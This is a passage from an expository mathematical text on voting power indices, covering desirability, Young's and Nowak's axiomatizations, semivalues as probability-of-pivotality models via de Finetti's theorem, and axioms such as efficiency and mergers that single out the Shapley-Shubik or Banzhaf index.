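Braham and Steffen take a third position, using a model by Philip Straffin in which some voters tend to vote alike. Their voting rule has a quota of 51 and weights 30, 26, 16, 12, 9 and 7. The largest voter decides independently. The next three all vote yes with the same probability $t$, which varies from proposal to proposal, and the last two vote yes with probability $1-t$. The largest voter has 18 swings and the second largest has 14, but the largest is pivotal with probability 0.40 and the second largest with probability 0.47. The second, third and fourth voters have a majority between them, and they often agree. Braham and Steffen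 conclude that power does increase with resources, but that a voter's resources include their place in the organisation as well as their votes. They have in mind bodies such as a bank's loan committee, where some members are there to expand credit and others to limit risk. But their index is not symmetric, because it depends on which voters belong to which group.

### Why desirability cannot separate the classical indices

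For symmetric indices that count all swings, reversals are impossible. Take any weighted count of swings with non-negative weights $p_s$, where $s$ is the number of other yes votes, such as either classical index. To compare voters $i$ and $j$, take each set $S$ of the remaining voters. Voter $i$ can have a swing with $S$ alone, which has weight $p_s$, or with $S$ and $j$, which has weight $p_{s+1}$, and the same goes for $j$ with the names exchanged. Subtracting the two totals gives

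$$\varphi_i(v) - \varphi_j(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} (p_s + p_{s+1}) \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) \big].$$

If $i$ is at least as desirable as $j$, no bracket is negative, so $\varphi_i(v) \ge \varphi_j(v)$. For B and C in the five-voter rule, the bracket is non-zero only for $S = \{A\}$. B's Banzhaf index therefore exceeds C's by $\tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac18$, and B's Shapley-Shubik index exceeds C's by $\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{30} = \tfrac{1}{12}$.

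The proof requires only that neighbouring weights have a non-negative sum. The index with $p_0 = 1$, $p_1 = -\tfrac12$ and $p_2 = 1$ therefore also respects desirability, even though it gives every council member a power of $-1$.

The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices can rank two voters differently only where desirability does not compare them. Napel takes an example from Straffin in which a proposal must pass two chambers. The first has members A, B, C and D and needs two yes votes. In the second, E has two votes and F, G and H have one each, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. A and F sit in different chambers, so neither can replace the other. A's Banzhaf index is 12/64 and F's is 11/64, but A's Shapley-Shubik index is 39/420 and F's is 44/420.

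### Strong monotonicity and Young's theorem

The marginal contribution of voter $i$ to a coalition $S$ is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Strong monotonicity requires that if all of $i$'s marginal contributions are at least as large under $v$ as under $w$, then $\varphi_i(v) \ge \varphi_i(w)$. For simple games, this means that a voter who keeps all their swings does not lose power. Any index with fixed non-negative weights on swings has this property, so strong monotonicity does not distinguish between the classical indices.

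It does exclude the normalised Banzhaf index, which respects desirability because dividing by a common total does not change the ranking. Suppose B wins with any one of A, C and D. B then has seven swings and the others have one each, so A's share is 1/10. If C and D can also win together, A keeps the same swing, but the total rises from ten to twelve and A's share falls to 1/12.

H. P. Young proved that on general cooperative games, where a coalition's worth can be any number, the Shapley value is the only value that is symmetric, strongly monotone and efficient (the payoffs add up to $v(N)$). He published the result first in Young (1982), *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, and then in Young (1985), *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*. It assumes neither additivity nor the null player axiom.

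The proof uses strong monotonicity only through a consequence called marginality, under which a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same payoff in both. In the game where every coalition is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. A null player's marginal contributions are all zero in any game, just as they are in this one, so null players always get zero.

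Every game is a sum of positive or negative multiples of unanimity games $u_T$, and the rest of the proof is by induction on the number of terms. With one term, $c\,u_T$, players outside $T$ get zero and the members of $T$ share $c$ equally. With several terms, consider a player outside at least one of the sets $T$. Deleting the terms whose sets do not contain this player leaves the player's marginal contributions, and therefore the player's payoff, unchanged. The resulting sum is shorter, so by induction that payoff is the Shapley value. Any players who belong to all the sets are interchangeable, so they share equally what efficiency leaves over, which is also their Shapley value.

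For example, in $u_{AB} + u_{AC}$ the set of all players is worth 2. B's marginal contributions are the same as in $u_{AB}$, so B gets 1/2. C likewise gets 1/2, and A gets the remaining 1.

### Young's theorem on simple games

Neither the zero game nor $u_{AB} + u_{AC}$ is a simple game, so the proof does not carry over. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives another proof for several classes of games and stresses that each class needs its own check. Simple games fail this check, since the index that gives every voter $1/n$ under every rule is symmetric, adds up to 1, and is strongly monotone because it never changes.

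Basteck and Huettner (2023) note in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* that dividing $v(N)$ equally violates marginality in general games. Other players can increase $v(N)$ without affecting a given player's marginal contributions. In a simple game $v(N)$ is always 1, so this cannot happen.

Adding the null player axiom excludes $1/n$ but does not restore uniqueness. In the three-voter rule where A needs B or C to win, suppose B and C each get a share of $x$ and A gets $1-2x$. Marginality and symmetry then require the same shares under the rule where A alone, or B and C together, can win. The axioms fix the shares for all other three-voter rules, and strong monotonicity holds for any $x$ from 0 to 1/4. The Shapley-Shubik index has $x = 1/6$ and the normalised Banzhaf index has $x = 1/5$.

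With four voters there is even more freedom. By marginality and symmetry, an index is a list of numbers, one for each possible set of swings. Up to relabelling the voters, there are 36 non-empty sets. Efficiency gives one equation for each of the 28 different rules, so at least eight numbers remain free. The Shapley-Shubik index strictly increases whenever a voter gains a swing, so any small enough change to its values that still satisfies these equations also preserves strong monotonicity.

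### Nowak's counterpart for the Banzhaf index

Nowak (1997), in *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, replaced efficiency with a condition on mergers that Ehud Lehrer had introduced in 1988. If voters $i$ and $j$ merge into a single voter $p$, and $v_p$ is the resulting rule with one voter fewer, 2-efficiency requires

$$\varphi_i(v) + \varphi_j(v) = \varphi_p(v_p).$$

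If A and B merge in the three-member council, they become a dictator with a power of 1. Before the merger, their Banzhaf indices are 1/2 each and add up to 1, while their Shapley-Shubik indices add up to 2/3. The Banzhaf index of a merged voter always equals the sum of the two voters' indices before the merger. For each set $S$ of other voters, the marginal contributions of $i$ and $j$ add up to $2[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S)]$, and the factor 2 cancels out because the merger halves the number of coalitions.

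The Banzhaf value extends the Banzhaf index to all cooperative games by the same formula. Nowak proved that it is the only value on these games that satisfies 2-efficiency, equal treatment, marginality and the dummy axiom. Merging two members of a unanimity game with $t$ members gives a unanimity game with $t-1$ members. By 2-efficiency, the merged player has the combined power of the two, and by equal treatment the two have equal power, so each member's power halves with every extra member. The rest of the proof is an induction like Young's, except that a player who belongs to every coalition in the game's unanimity decomposition is merged with one who does not, which gives a game with one fewer player.

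Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, later found that the dummy axiom and 2-efficiency are enough on their own. The argument is short for simple games. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the powers of A, B and C when all three must agree. Merging C into A gives the two-voter unanimity game, in which A has $a + c$. Merging C into B gives the same game, in which B has $b + c$. Merging the last two voters gives a dictator with power 1, so $a + b + 2c = 1$. Similarly, merging A first gives $2a + b + c = 1$, and merging B first gives $a + 2b + c = 1$. Hence $a = b = c = 1/4$, and each voter in the two-voter game has 1/2.

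The same steps work for the rule where any one voter is enough, and the dummy axiom covers dictators, so this settles all rules with two voters. With three or more voters, 2-efficiency gives the sum of each pair's power from a smaller rule, and the sums for AB, AC and BC determine A's power. Marginality is therefore not needed unless one also allows rules under which an extra yes vote can turn a win into a loss. Casajus gives an index that equals the Banzhaf index if the set of all voters wins and is zero for everyone if it loses. This index satisfies the dummy axiom and 2-efficiency but violates marginality.

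## What the shared axioms leave open: a distribution of votes

For a fixed set of $n$ voters, symmetry, transfer, positivity and the dummy axiom allow any non-negative weight $p_s$ for a swing with $s$ other yes votes, as long as the weights of all coalitions of other voters add up to 1:

$$\sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{s}\, p_s = 1.$$

For a chamber of 100 members, that leaves 99 free numbers. The axioms so far don't connect the index for 100 voters with the index for 99, though people who use power indices often want to compare bodies of different sizes.

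### Bodies of every size

Suppose the three-member council admits a null voter, D, whose vote never affects the outcome. A, B and C decide as before, so their power should stay the same. A semivalue is an index that satisfies the four axioms for every finite set of voters and gives the other voters the same power when null voters join or leave.

Let $p_{n,s}$ be the weight, in a body of $n$ voters, of a swing with $s$ other yes votes. When D joins, each of A's old swings splits into two, one with D voting no and one with D voting yes. The two new weights must add up to the old one:

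$$p_{n,s} = p_{n+1,s} + p_{n+1,s+1}.$$

Both classical indices pass this test. The Banzhaf weight of a swing is 1/4 for three voters, which equals the sum of the two matching weights for four voters, 1/8 + 1/8. The Shapley-Shubik weight of a swing with no other yes votes is 1/3 for three voters, which equals the corresponding sum for four voters, 1/4 + 1/12.

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, which appeared in a journal in 1981, found all the solutions. For every probability distribution $\mu$ on the interval $[0,1]$, the weights

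$$p_{n,s} = \int_0^1 x^s (1-x)^{n-1-s}\, d\mu(x)$$

define a semivalue. Every semivalue arises in this way, and different distributions give different semivalues.

Their theorem covers all cooperative games and uses linearity, whereas a theorem about voting rules needs the transfer axiom. Ezra Einy adapted it to simple games in *Semivalues of simple games* (1987) by showing that every semivalue on simple games extends uniquely to all cooperative games.

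### A common probability of voting yes

The integral describes a random vote in which a number $x$ is drawn from $\mu$ and each voter then votes yes with probability $x$, independently of the others. Given $x$, the probability that a particular set of $s$ other voters votes yes and the remaining $n-1-s$ vote no is $x^s(1-x)^{n-1-s}$. Averaging this over $\mu$ gives $p_{n,s}$, so a voter's index is the probability of being pivotal. One can think of $x$ as a proposal's general appeal, which varies between proposals.

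A member of a unanimity game with $t$ members is pivotal if the other $t-1$ members all vote yes, so

$$f(t) = \int_0^1 x^{t-1}\, d\mu(x),$$

which is the average of $x^{t-1}$. If $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, this is $1/t$, the Shapley-Shubik value. If $x$ is always 1/2, it is $1/2^{t-1}$, the Banzhaf value.

Consider the five-voter rule with quota 51 and weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15. If each voter independently votes yes with probability $x$, voter A is pivotal with probability $x + 3x^2 - 5x^3 + x^4$, which is the formula $f(2) + 3f(3) - 5f(4) + f(5)$ with $x^{t-1}$ in place of $f(t)$. The probability is $x - 2x^3 + x^4$ for B and $2x^2 - 3x^3 + x^4$ for C.

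| Distribution of $x$ | $f(t)$ | Three-member council, each | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 (Banzhaf) | $1/2^{t-1}$ | 0.500 | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0.188 |
| Uniform (Shapley-Shubik) | $1/t$ | 0.333 | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.117 |
| Density $6x(1-x)$ | $6/((t+1)(t+2))$ | 0.400 | 0.543 | 0.243 | 0.143 |
| Always 0.9 | $0.9^{t-1}$ | 0.180 | 0.341 | 0.098 | 0.089 |

The third distribution favours middle values of $x$, and its numbers lie between those of the two classical distributions. In the last row almost everyone votes yes, so most proposals pass whatever A does. If $x$ is always 1, only voters with a veto have any power, and each has a power of 1. If $x$ is always 0, the result is the dictatorial index, which gives power only to voters who can pass a proposal alone.

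*The Prediction Value* (Koster, Kurz and colleagues, 2013) calls the members with a fixed $x$ strictly between 0 and 1 binomial semivalues. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) calls them weighted Banzhaf values, and also lists a family in which $x$ follows a beta distribution.

The spread of $x$ also limits total power. Given $x$, the voters' chances of being pivotal add up to the rate at which the proposal's chance of passing rises with $x$. The chance of passing rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ does, so if the density of $x$ never exceeds $M$, the total power under any rule is at most $M$. This bound is 3/2 for the density $6x(1-x)$ and 1 for the uniform distribution. The Banzhaf index has no such limit, and its total under simple majority with 101 voters is about 8.

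#### Votes and arrival times

A uniform $x$ gives the same index as a random ordering of the voters because drawing each voter's arrival time independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 makes all orderings equally likely. If $i$ arrives at time $x$, each other voter has already arrived with probability $x$.

Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, describes every semivalue with a model in which the other voters arrive at uniformly random times and $i$'s own time is drawn from $\mu$. Under the Banzhaf index, each voter then expects to arrive exactly halfway through, and Weber objects that these expectations are incompatible. The objection is fair for arrival times, since the voters cannot all be in the middle, but it does not apply to the voting model, where every voter can have probability one half of voting yes.

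In the voting model, voter $i$'s semivalue is the probability that $i$ is pivotal, not conditional on $i$'s own vote. Suppose A and B must both vote yes for a proposal to pass, and let $x$ be uniform. A is pivotal if B votes yes, so A's semivalue is 1/2. Conditioning on A's vote would change this probability, because $x$ is probably high if A has voted yes and low if A has voted no. The chance that B votes yes is 2/3 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

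### Why the numbers are moments

The averages of $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on are the moments of a distribution, so the theorem amounts to a statement about which sequences are moments. Dubey and colleagues prove it by working backwards from unanimity. In a body of $n$ voters who must all agree, a voter's only swing is the one in which all the others vote yes, so $p_{n,n-1} = f(n)$. The link between neighbouring sizes then gives all other weights by subtraction, for example

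$$p_{2,0} = f(1) - f(2), \qquad p_{3,1} = f(2) - f(3), \qquad p_{3,0} = f(1) - 2f(2) + f(3).$$

The sequence $f(1), f(2), \dots$ thus determines the index for bodies of every size. The dummy axiom sets $f(1) = 1$. Positivity requires every weight to be non-negative, so the sequence can never increase, and neither can its successive drops, the drops between those drops, and so on.

In 1921 Felix Hausdorff showed that a sequence starting with 1 has this property exactly when it is the moment sequence of a probability distribution on $[0,1]$. That distribution is unique, because two distributions with the same moments give every polynomial the same average, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval as closely as one likes.

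A few moments of a distribution are sometimes enough to determine it. If $f(2) = 1/2$ and $f(3) = 1/4$, then $x$ has average 1/2 and $x^2$ has average 1/4, so the variance of $x$ is zero. Therefore $x$ is always 1/2, and the index is the Banzhaf index.

Dubey and colleagues give a second proof, which starts from the votes. They fix a voter $i$ and arrange infinitely many potential other voters in a sequence. For any finite group of these others, the semivalue's weights are the probabilities of each pattern of yes and no votes. The link between sizes makes the probabilities for different groups consistent, so they describe one infinite random sequence of votes. By symmetry, this sequence is exchangeable, meaning that swapping voters does not change the probabilities.

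Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones is a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences. Such a sequence behaves as if one were "repeatedly flipping a coin whose weight is drawn from some distribution" (*Computable de Finetti measures*, 2009). This distribution is unique (Konstantopoulos and Yuan, *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures*, 2015). In the voting model, the coin's weight is $x$.

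The two proofs are close relatives, since Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, derives de Finetti's result from moments.

In the second proof, the common $x$ follows from assuming that all voters are interchangeable and that their number has no upper limit. Any dependence between their votes must then take the form of a shared probability, even though the proof does not assume that voters react to the same proposal in similar ways.

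### Three voters are not enough

De Finetti's theorem fails for finite sequences, so the requirement that the index work for every number of voters matters. With exactly three voters, let $p_0 = p_2 = 0$ and $p_1 = 1/2$, so that a voter's swing counts only if exactly one of the other two votes yes. This index satisfies all four axioms because it is symmetric and satisfies transfer, no weight is negative, and the weights of the four coalitions of other voters add up to 1. In terms of unanimity games, $f(1) = 1$, $f(2) = 1/2$ and $f(3) = 0$.

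Under majority rule, each council member has two swings and a power of 1. These powers cannot all be probabilities of being pivotal under the same distribution of votes, because every member would then have to be pivotal every time. A member is pivotal only when the other two disagree, and three people who each vote yes or no cannot all disagree with one another. In a split vote only the two members on the larger side are pivotal, and in a unanimous vote no one is, so no symmetric distribution gives each member a probability above 2/3.

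The four axioms do not rule this out because they give each voter a separate distribution over the votes of the others. A's distribution, in which B and C always disagree, is possible on its own, and so are the other two, but no single distribution over the votes of A, B and C is consistent with all three.

Adding a null voter D creates a contradiction within A's own distribution. A's power under majority rule with B and C is 1, so B and C always disagree. By symmetry, the same argument applies with B or C as the null voter instead of D, so C and D always disagree, and so do B and D. No distribution can make all three pairs disagree at once. The weights lead to the same conclusion. Since $p_{3,0} = p_{4,0} + p_{4,1}$ and $p_{3,2} = p_{4,2} + p_{4,3}$ are both zero, all four weights for four voters are zero, but they have to add up to 1.

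Konstantopoulos and Yuan note that, in general, if exactly $k$ of $n$ voters vote yes, with $0 < k < n$ and all choices of the $k$ equally likely, no exchangeable distribution for $n+1$ voters gives this distribution for $n$ of them. The smallest case is $n = 2$ and $k = 1$, as with the two other voters in the council, of whom exactly one votes yes.

One could also require consistency only for bodies of up to $N$ voters. A council member then has the most power if the other $N-1$ voters split as evenly as possible between yes and no, because this makes two of them most likely to disagree.

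| Largest body | Highest possible power in the three-member council |
|---|---|
| 3 voters | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 2/3 |
| 6 or 7 | 3/5 |
| 101 | 50/99 |
| No limit | 1/2 |

The limit is the Banzhaf value, so no semivalue gives the members of a three-member council more power than the Banzhaf index does. The table also shows that an index that is consistent up to a few hundred voters behaves almost like a semivalue in a small committee, so the theorem does not really depend on infinitely many voters.

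A semivalue cannot represent a committee whose members tend to take opposite sides, because it corresponds to votes that are independent given a common $x$. Mai (2019) notes in *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* that the correlation between two of $d$ exchangeable variables cannot be lower than $-1/(d-1)$, and that it cannot be negative if the variables are conditionally independent in this way.

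Another example that is ruled out comes from Moshé Machover and is discussed by Koster and colleagues. Five voters decide by simple majority. The twenty patterns with two or three yes votes never occur, and the other twelve are equally likely. A voter is pivotal only if the other four split two against two, which never happens, so everyone has zero power. Koster and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since ten of the twelve patterns have a lone dissenter and the votes are far from settled in advance. The index given by this distribution satisfies all four axioms for exactly five voters, but it is not a semivalue. A semivalue gives zero power under majority rule only if $x$ is always 0 or 1, in which case every vote is unanimous.

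### Where the distribution came in

None of the four axioms mentions votes or probabilities, but together they imply a probability distribution over patterns of votes. Under transfer, losing a given swing reduces a voter's power by the same amount whatever the rest of the rule looks like, so every pattern of votes has a fixed number attached to it. Positivity makes these numbers non-negative, and the dummy axiom makes them add up to 1.

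*Semivalues as power indices* (2003), which works with simple games from the start, also stresses that transfer is crucial. Weber states the assumption explicitly, replacing transfer with the requirement that a voter's power be a sum of constants, one for each coalition that wins and another for each that loses. These constants cannot depend on the voting rule.

So under transfer, people vote with the same probabilities whatever the voting rule is. To see that this is a real restriction, consider an index that equals the Shapley-Shubik index if some voter has a veto and the Banzhaf index otherwise. In the voting model, $x$ is uniform under rules with a veto player and always 1/2 under other rules. Every value of this index is a probability of being pivotal. It is symmetric and never negative, dictators get 1, null voters get 0, and adding a null voter changes nothing. But it violates transfer.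 Take the rule in which A needs B or C, and combine it with the rule in which B and C must agree:

| Rule | Veto player? | A's power |
|---|---|---|
| A needs B or C | yes | 2/3 |
| B and C must agree | yes | 0 |
| Join: any two of the three | no | 1/2 |
| Meet: all three must agree | yes | 1/3 |

A's power under the two original rules adds up to 2/3, but under the join and meet it adds up to 5/6.

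How people vote might depend on the rule. If every member has a veto, nobody will table a proposal without first checking that it suits everyone, so yes votes should be more common than in a council that decides by majority. Someone who wants to measure power in practice could reasonably reject the transfer axiom for this reason. The defence is that an a priori index is used to compare rules, and it can isolate the effect of the rule only if everything else, including how people vote, stays the same. I find this defence convincing for comparing designs of a council that does not yet exist, but less so for comparing two councils that have been at work for decades.

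### Why more shared axioms do not help

The theorem shows that adding more axioms that everybody accepts cannot single out one index if every semivalue satisfies them. Strong monotonicity and respect for desirability are axioms of this kind, as is any other property that follows from an index being the probability that a voter is pivotal in the voting model.

An axiom that only the two classical indices are known to satisfy is not much better. If two indices satisfy the four axioms, so does their average, and its distribution is the average of the two distributions. Averaging the classical indices gives each council member 5/12. In the matching voting model, a fair coin toss before each vote decides whether $x$ is set to $1/2$ or drawn uniformly. Any other proportions also work. If the new axiom is a linear equation, as transfer and symmetry are, and both classical indices satisfy it, so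 does every mixture of them.

Self-duality is a plausible axiom that both classical indices satisfy, and it excludes some semivalues. The dual of a rule, in which blocking coalitions win, swaps the roles of yes and no, so a semivalue gives voters the same power under a rule and its dual exactly when $x$ and $1-x$ have the same distribution. This rules out the index with $x$ always 0.9. For bodies of three voters, self-duality sets $f(2) = 1/2$, but $f(3)$ can still be anything from 1/4, the Banzhaf value, to 1/2, where $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The Shapley-Shubik value is 1/3. Abe needs other axioms besides self-duality to single out one index, including that total power equals 1, which most semivalues violate.

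Singling out one index therefore requires at least one axiom that other members of the family do not satisfy, and accepting that axiom amounts to choosing a distribution.

#### Rules that no semivalue can tell apart

All semivalues also depend only on the number of swings each voter has for each number of other yes votes. If these counts are the same under two rules, every semivalue gives each voter the same power under both.

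This example compares two voting rules for five voters, A to E. Under both rules, any three votes are enough to pass a proposal, and one vote is never enough. The pairs that can pass a proposal are AB, BC, CD and DE under the first rule, and AE, BC, BD and CD under the second. No relabelling of the voters turns one rule into the other, because any two of B, C and D can pass a proposal under the second rule, and the first rule has no such group of three. But under both rules, A and E each belong to one winning pair, and B, C and D each belong to two.

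| Voter | Swings with one other yes vote | Swings with two | Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, E (each) | 1 | 3 | 4/16 | 3/20 |
| B, C, D (each) | 2 | 4 | 6/16 | 7/30 |

The table is the same for both rules, so it makes no difference which distribution one chooses for $x$.

In *What Semivalues Cannot See*, Fried (2026) searched all 7,579 simple games with five voters and found pairs like this. None of the pairs included a weighted game, and Fried conjectures that this is a general pattern. The two rules in the example have no weights either. Under the second, for instance, AE and BC win while AB and CE lose, although each pair of coalitions contains the same four voters. For cooperative games in general, describing a game takes $2^n - 1$ numbers, but all semivalues together provide only $n^2 - n + 1$. That is 21 out of 31 for five players and 91 out of 1,023 for ten.

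Fried attributes the loss to symmetry, and the example supports this. Suppose E always votes yes, and B, C and D vote independently, each voting yes with probability 1/2. Under the first rule, A is pivotal if exactly one of B and C votes yes and D votes no, which has probability 1/4. Under the second, A is pivotal if at most one of B, C and D votes yes, which has probability 1/2.

### Voters who are not interchangeable

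Weber characterises the indices that remain without symmetry. A value for voter $i$ gives a number for $i$'s power under each rule. Weber requires this number to be between 0 and 1, to equal $v(\{i\})$ if $i$ is a dummy, and to be a tally with fixed constants. The values with these properties are exactly those of the form

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p^i_S\, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big],$$

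where the weights $p^i_S$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Weber calls these probabilistic values. The weight can now depend on who the members of $S$ are, as well as on how many there are, and each voter has a separate list.

The proof starts from the fact that a tally can be written as a sum of constants $c_T$ over the winning coalitions $T$. If $i$ is outside a non-empty set $T$, then $i$ is a null player in the unanimity game $u_T$, so the constants of all coalitions that contain $T$ add up to zero. Working down from the largest such $T$ gives $c_{T \cup \{i\}} = -c_T$ each time, so the tally is a weighted sum of $i$'s swings. The weight of a swing $S$ is not negative, because it equals $i$'s power under the rule where the winning coalitions are exactly those that contain $S$ and at least one more voter, and $S$ is $i$'s only swing under that rule. The weights add up to 1 because a dictator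 has every swing and a power of 1.

The straightforward way to get a probabilistic value is to start with a possibly asymmetric distribution over everyone's votes. Braham and Steffen do this with a model from Straffin in which some voters tend to vote alike and others the opposite way.

But a probabilistic value need not come from such a distribution. Abe's alphabetical index, for example, uses only the alphabetical order and its reverse. With three voters, A's weights are 1/2 for the empty coalition and 1/2 for BC, so B and C always agree. C's weights make A and B always agree. B's weights are 1/2 for A alone and 1/2 for C alone, so A and C always disagree. No distribution of three votes has all three properties, much as in the symmetric case with three voters. Here adding null voters does not help, since without symmetry a new voter need not behave like the old ones.

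This does not trouble Weber, who reads the weights as subjective. $p^i_S$ is the probability $i$ assigns to $S$ being the coalition that invites $i$ to join, and different voters can hold different beliefs. Weber's 1988 chapter *Probabilistic values for games* argues that such assessments may rest on private information, so there is no reason to expect them to add up to the total payoff. That is reasonable for advising a single voter about their prospects. If the numbers are meant to compare voters in the same body, it is harder to say what a comparison between A's beliefs and B's beliefs measures.

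Even when the weights come from a single distribution of votes, they omit how $i$'s own vote is related to the others. Koster and colleagues give an example with three voters in which a proposal passes if voter 3 and at least one of the other two support it. Voters 2 and 3 always vote against each other, so whenever 1 and 2 vote yes, 3 votes no and the proposal fails. A measure based on how the others vote when 3 votes no counts this as a swing for 3, since 3's support would have made the proposal pass. But 3 never votes yes when 2 does, so 3 never uses this swing.

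## The axioms that single out one index

Every semivalue corresponds to a distribution of $x$, the probability of voting yes that all voters share. If $t$ voters must all agree, each has power $f(t)$, which is the average of $x^{t-1}$. An axiom that fixes $f(t)$ for every $t$ therefore singles out one semivalue and its distribution of $x$.

### A total of one

Efficiency requires the voters' indices to add up to 1 under every rule. For unanimity games this means $t f(t) = 1$, so $x$ is uniform and the index is the Shapley-Shubik index.

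Dubey's theorem of 1975 does not need the whole definition of a semivalue. For a single fixed set of voters, only the Shapley-Shubik index satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom, transfer and efficiency. The axioms leave no choice on unanimity games, and transfer settles every other rule by induction on the number of its minimal winning coalitions $T_1, \dots, T_k$. If $w$ is the join of the unanimity games of the first $k-1$, then

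$$\varphi(v) = \varphi(w) + \varphi(u_{T_k}) - \varphi(w \wedge u_{T_k}).$$

The rule $w$ has $k-1$ minimal winning coalitions. The meet $w \wedge u_{T_k}$ is the join of the unanimity games on $T_1 \cup T_k, \dots, T_{k-1} \cup T_k$, so it has at most $k-1$ minimal winning coalitions. The induction hypothesis covers all three terms on the right, so $\varphi(v)$ can take only one value.

For example, let A have two votes, let B, C and D have one each, and let the quota be 3. The minimal winning coalitions are AB, AC, AD and BCD. Adding them one at a time gives:

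| Minimal winning coalitions so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| AB, AC | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| AB, AC, AD | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| AB, AC, AD, BCD | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In the third row, the meet of the previous rule with $u_{AD}$ is the join of $u_{ABD}$ and $u_{ACD}$, in which A has power 5/12. A's new power is therefore $\tfrac23 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac5{12} = \tfrac34$. In the last row, A gains nothing from $u_{BCD}$ and loses the 1/4 that it has when all four must agree.

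This argument shows that at most one index has the four properties, and the Shapley-Shubik index does have them.

The proof uses efficiency only for unanimity games, and transfer extends the total of 1 to all other rules. Without transfer, efficiency does little to determine the index for those rules. Abe gives every voter $1/n$ under two rules, the one where voter 1 needs at least one of the others and its dual, and keeps the Shapley-Shubik values everywhere else. This index still satisfies efficiency, equal treatment, the null player axiom and self-duality.

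To single out Shapley-Shubik among semivalues, efficiency also has to hold for bodies of every size. Suppose $x$ is $\tfrac12 \pm \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{12}}$ (about 0.211 or 0.789), with equal probability. The averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ are then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the resulting index agrees with Shapley-Shubik under every rule with up to four voters. The two indices first differ at five voters, where $f(5)$ is 7/36 instead of 1/5.

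Requiring power to add up to 1 makes sense if a winning coalition has a fixed prize to divide, because the shares have to add up to the prize. But Haimanko points out that in many votes the winners gain nothing they could divide. The benefit may be a public good, or "winning" may just mean that the coalition is large enough to pass a proposal. There is then no obvious reason why total power should stay the same when the rule changes from majority to unanimity.

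### Total swings and mergers

*Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* keeps Dubey's other axioms and changes the total. On the scale used here, the voters' indices must add up to the number of swings of all voters together, divided by $2^{n-1}$. In a unanimity game each of the $t$ members has $2^{n-t}$ swings, one for each way the outsiders can vote, so

$$t f(t) = \frac{t\, 2^{n-t}}{2^{n-1}}, \qquad f(t) = \frac{1}{2^{t-1}}.$$

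These are the moments of an $x$ that is always 1/2. The extension to other rules works as in Dubey's proof. *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values* calls this condition the total power property and notes that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that has it.

The axiom is close to circular, because the total it prescribes is the sum of the Banzhaf indices. One could also characterise the semivalue with $x$ always 0.9 by prescribing the sum of its own values. The theorem does prove that symmetry, transfer and the null player axiom allow only one way of spreading a given total over the voters, but it gives no reason to prefer this total to any other.

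*An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988) replaces the axiom fixing total power with a condition on mergers, which is easier to judge without knowing the Banzhaf formula. Nowak later used a version called 2-efficiency. For unanimity games it requires $f(t-1) = 2f(t)$, where $f(t)$ is the value of each member of a unanimity coalition of size $t$, and this gives the Banzhaf values.

The same condition follows from comparing the weights of the swings. Let $S$ be a set of $s$ voters without $i$ and $j$. In the sum $\varphi_i(v) + \varphi_j(v)$, the terms for $S \cup \{i\}$ and $S \cup \{j\}$, where exactly one of the two votes yes, have coefficient $p_s - p_{s+1}$. After the merger $i$ and $j$ can no longer vote differently, so these terms disappear. The two sides are equal under every rule only if $p_s = p_{s+1}$, which means that a swing counts the same however many others vote yes.

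Lehrer needed only an inequality, which requires that a merger never reduces the combined power of the two voters. For semivalues a short argument shows why this is enough:

- If A and B must agree, each has the average of $x$. Merging them gives a dictator, so twice this average is at most 1.
- If either of them is enough, each has the average of $1-x$, and twice this is also at most 1. So the average of $x$ is exactly 1/2.
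- If A, B and C must all agree, merging two of them gives $f(2) \ge 2f(3)$, so the average of $x^2$ is at most 1/4. With an average of 1/2 for $x$ it cannot be less, so $x$ is always 1/2.

The Shapley-Shubik index fails at the last step, because the combined power of two voters falls from 2/3 to 1/2 when they merge.

Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, follow a 1998 argument by Felsenthal and Machover and argue that it is unreasonable to demand that mergers never hurt, because members of a bloc give up the freedom to vote differently from each other, and adding another vote to an already large bloc often achieves little. Abizadeh and Vetta think one can only expect a bloc to be at least as powerful as its strongest member was alone.

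Under the Banzhaf index, if all three members of the majority council merge, their combined power falls from 3/2 to 1. Merging A and B preserves their joint power of 1 but makes C a null voter, so C's power of 1/2 is lost before C joins the bloc. The axiom therefore holds for pairs and fails for triples, and it is hard to see why intuition should be reliable for pairs but not for triples. By contrast, under the Shapley-Shubik index, merging all the voters always preserves total power, but merging two may not preserve their joint power.

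### Equivalence to individual power

*The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index* (2018), also by Haimanko, weakens the merger condition further. It requires only that the combined power of any two voters under any rule equal the power of some single voter under some rule. Together with transfer, symmetry, the dummy axiom and a stronger form of positivity, this condition singles out the Banzhaf index.

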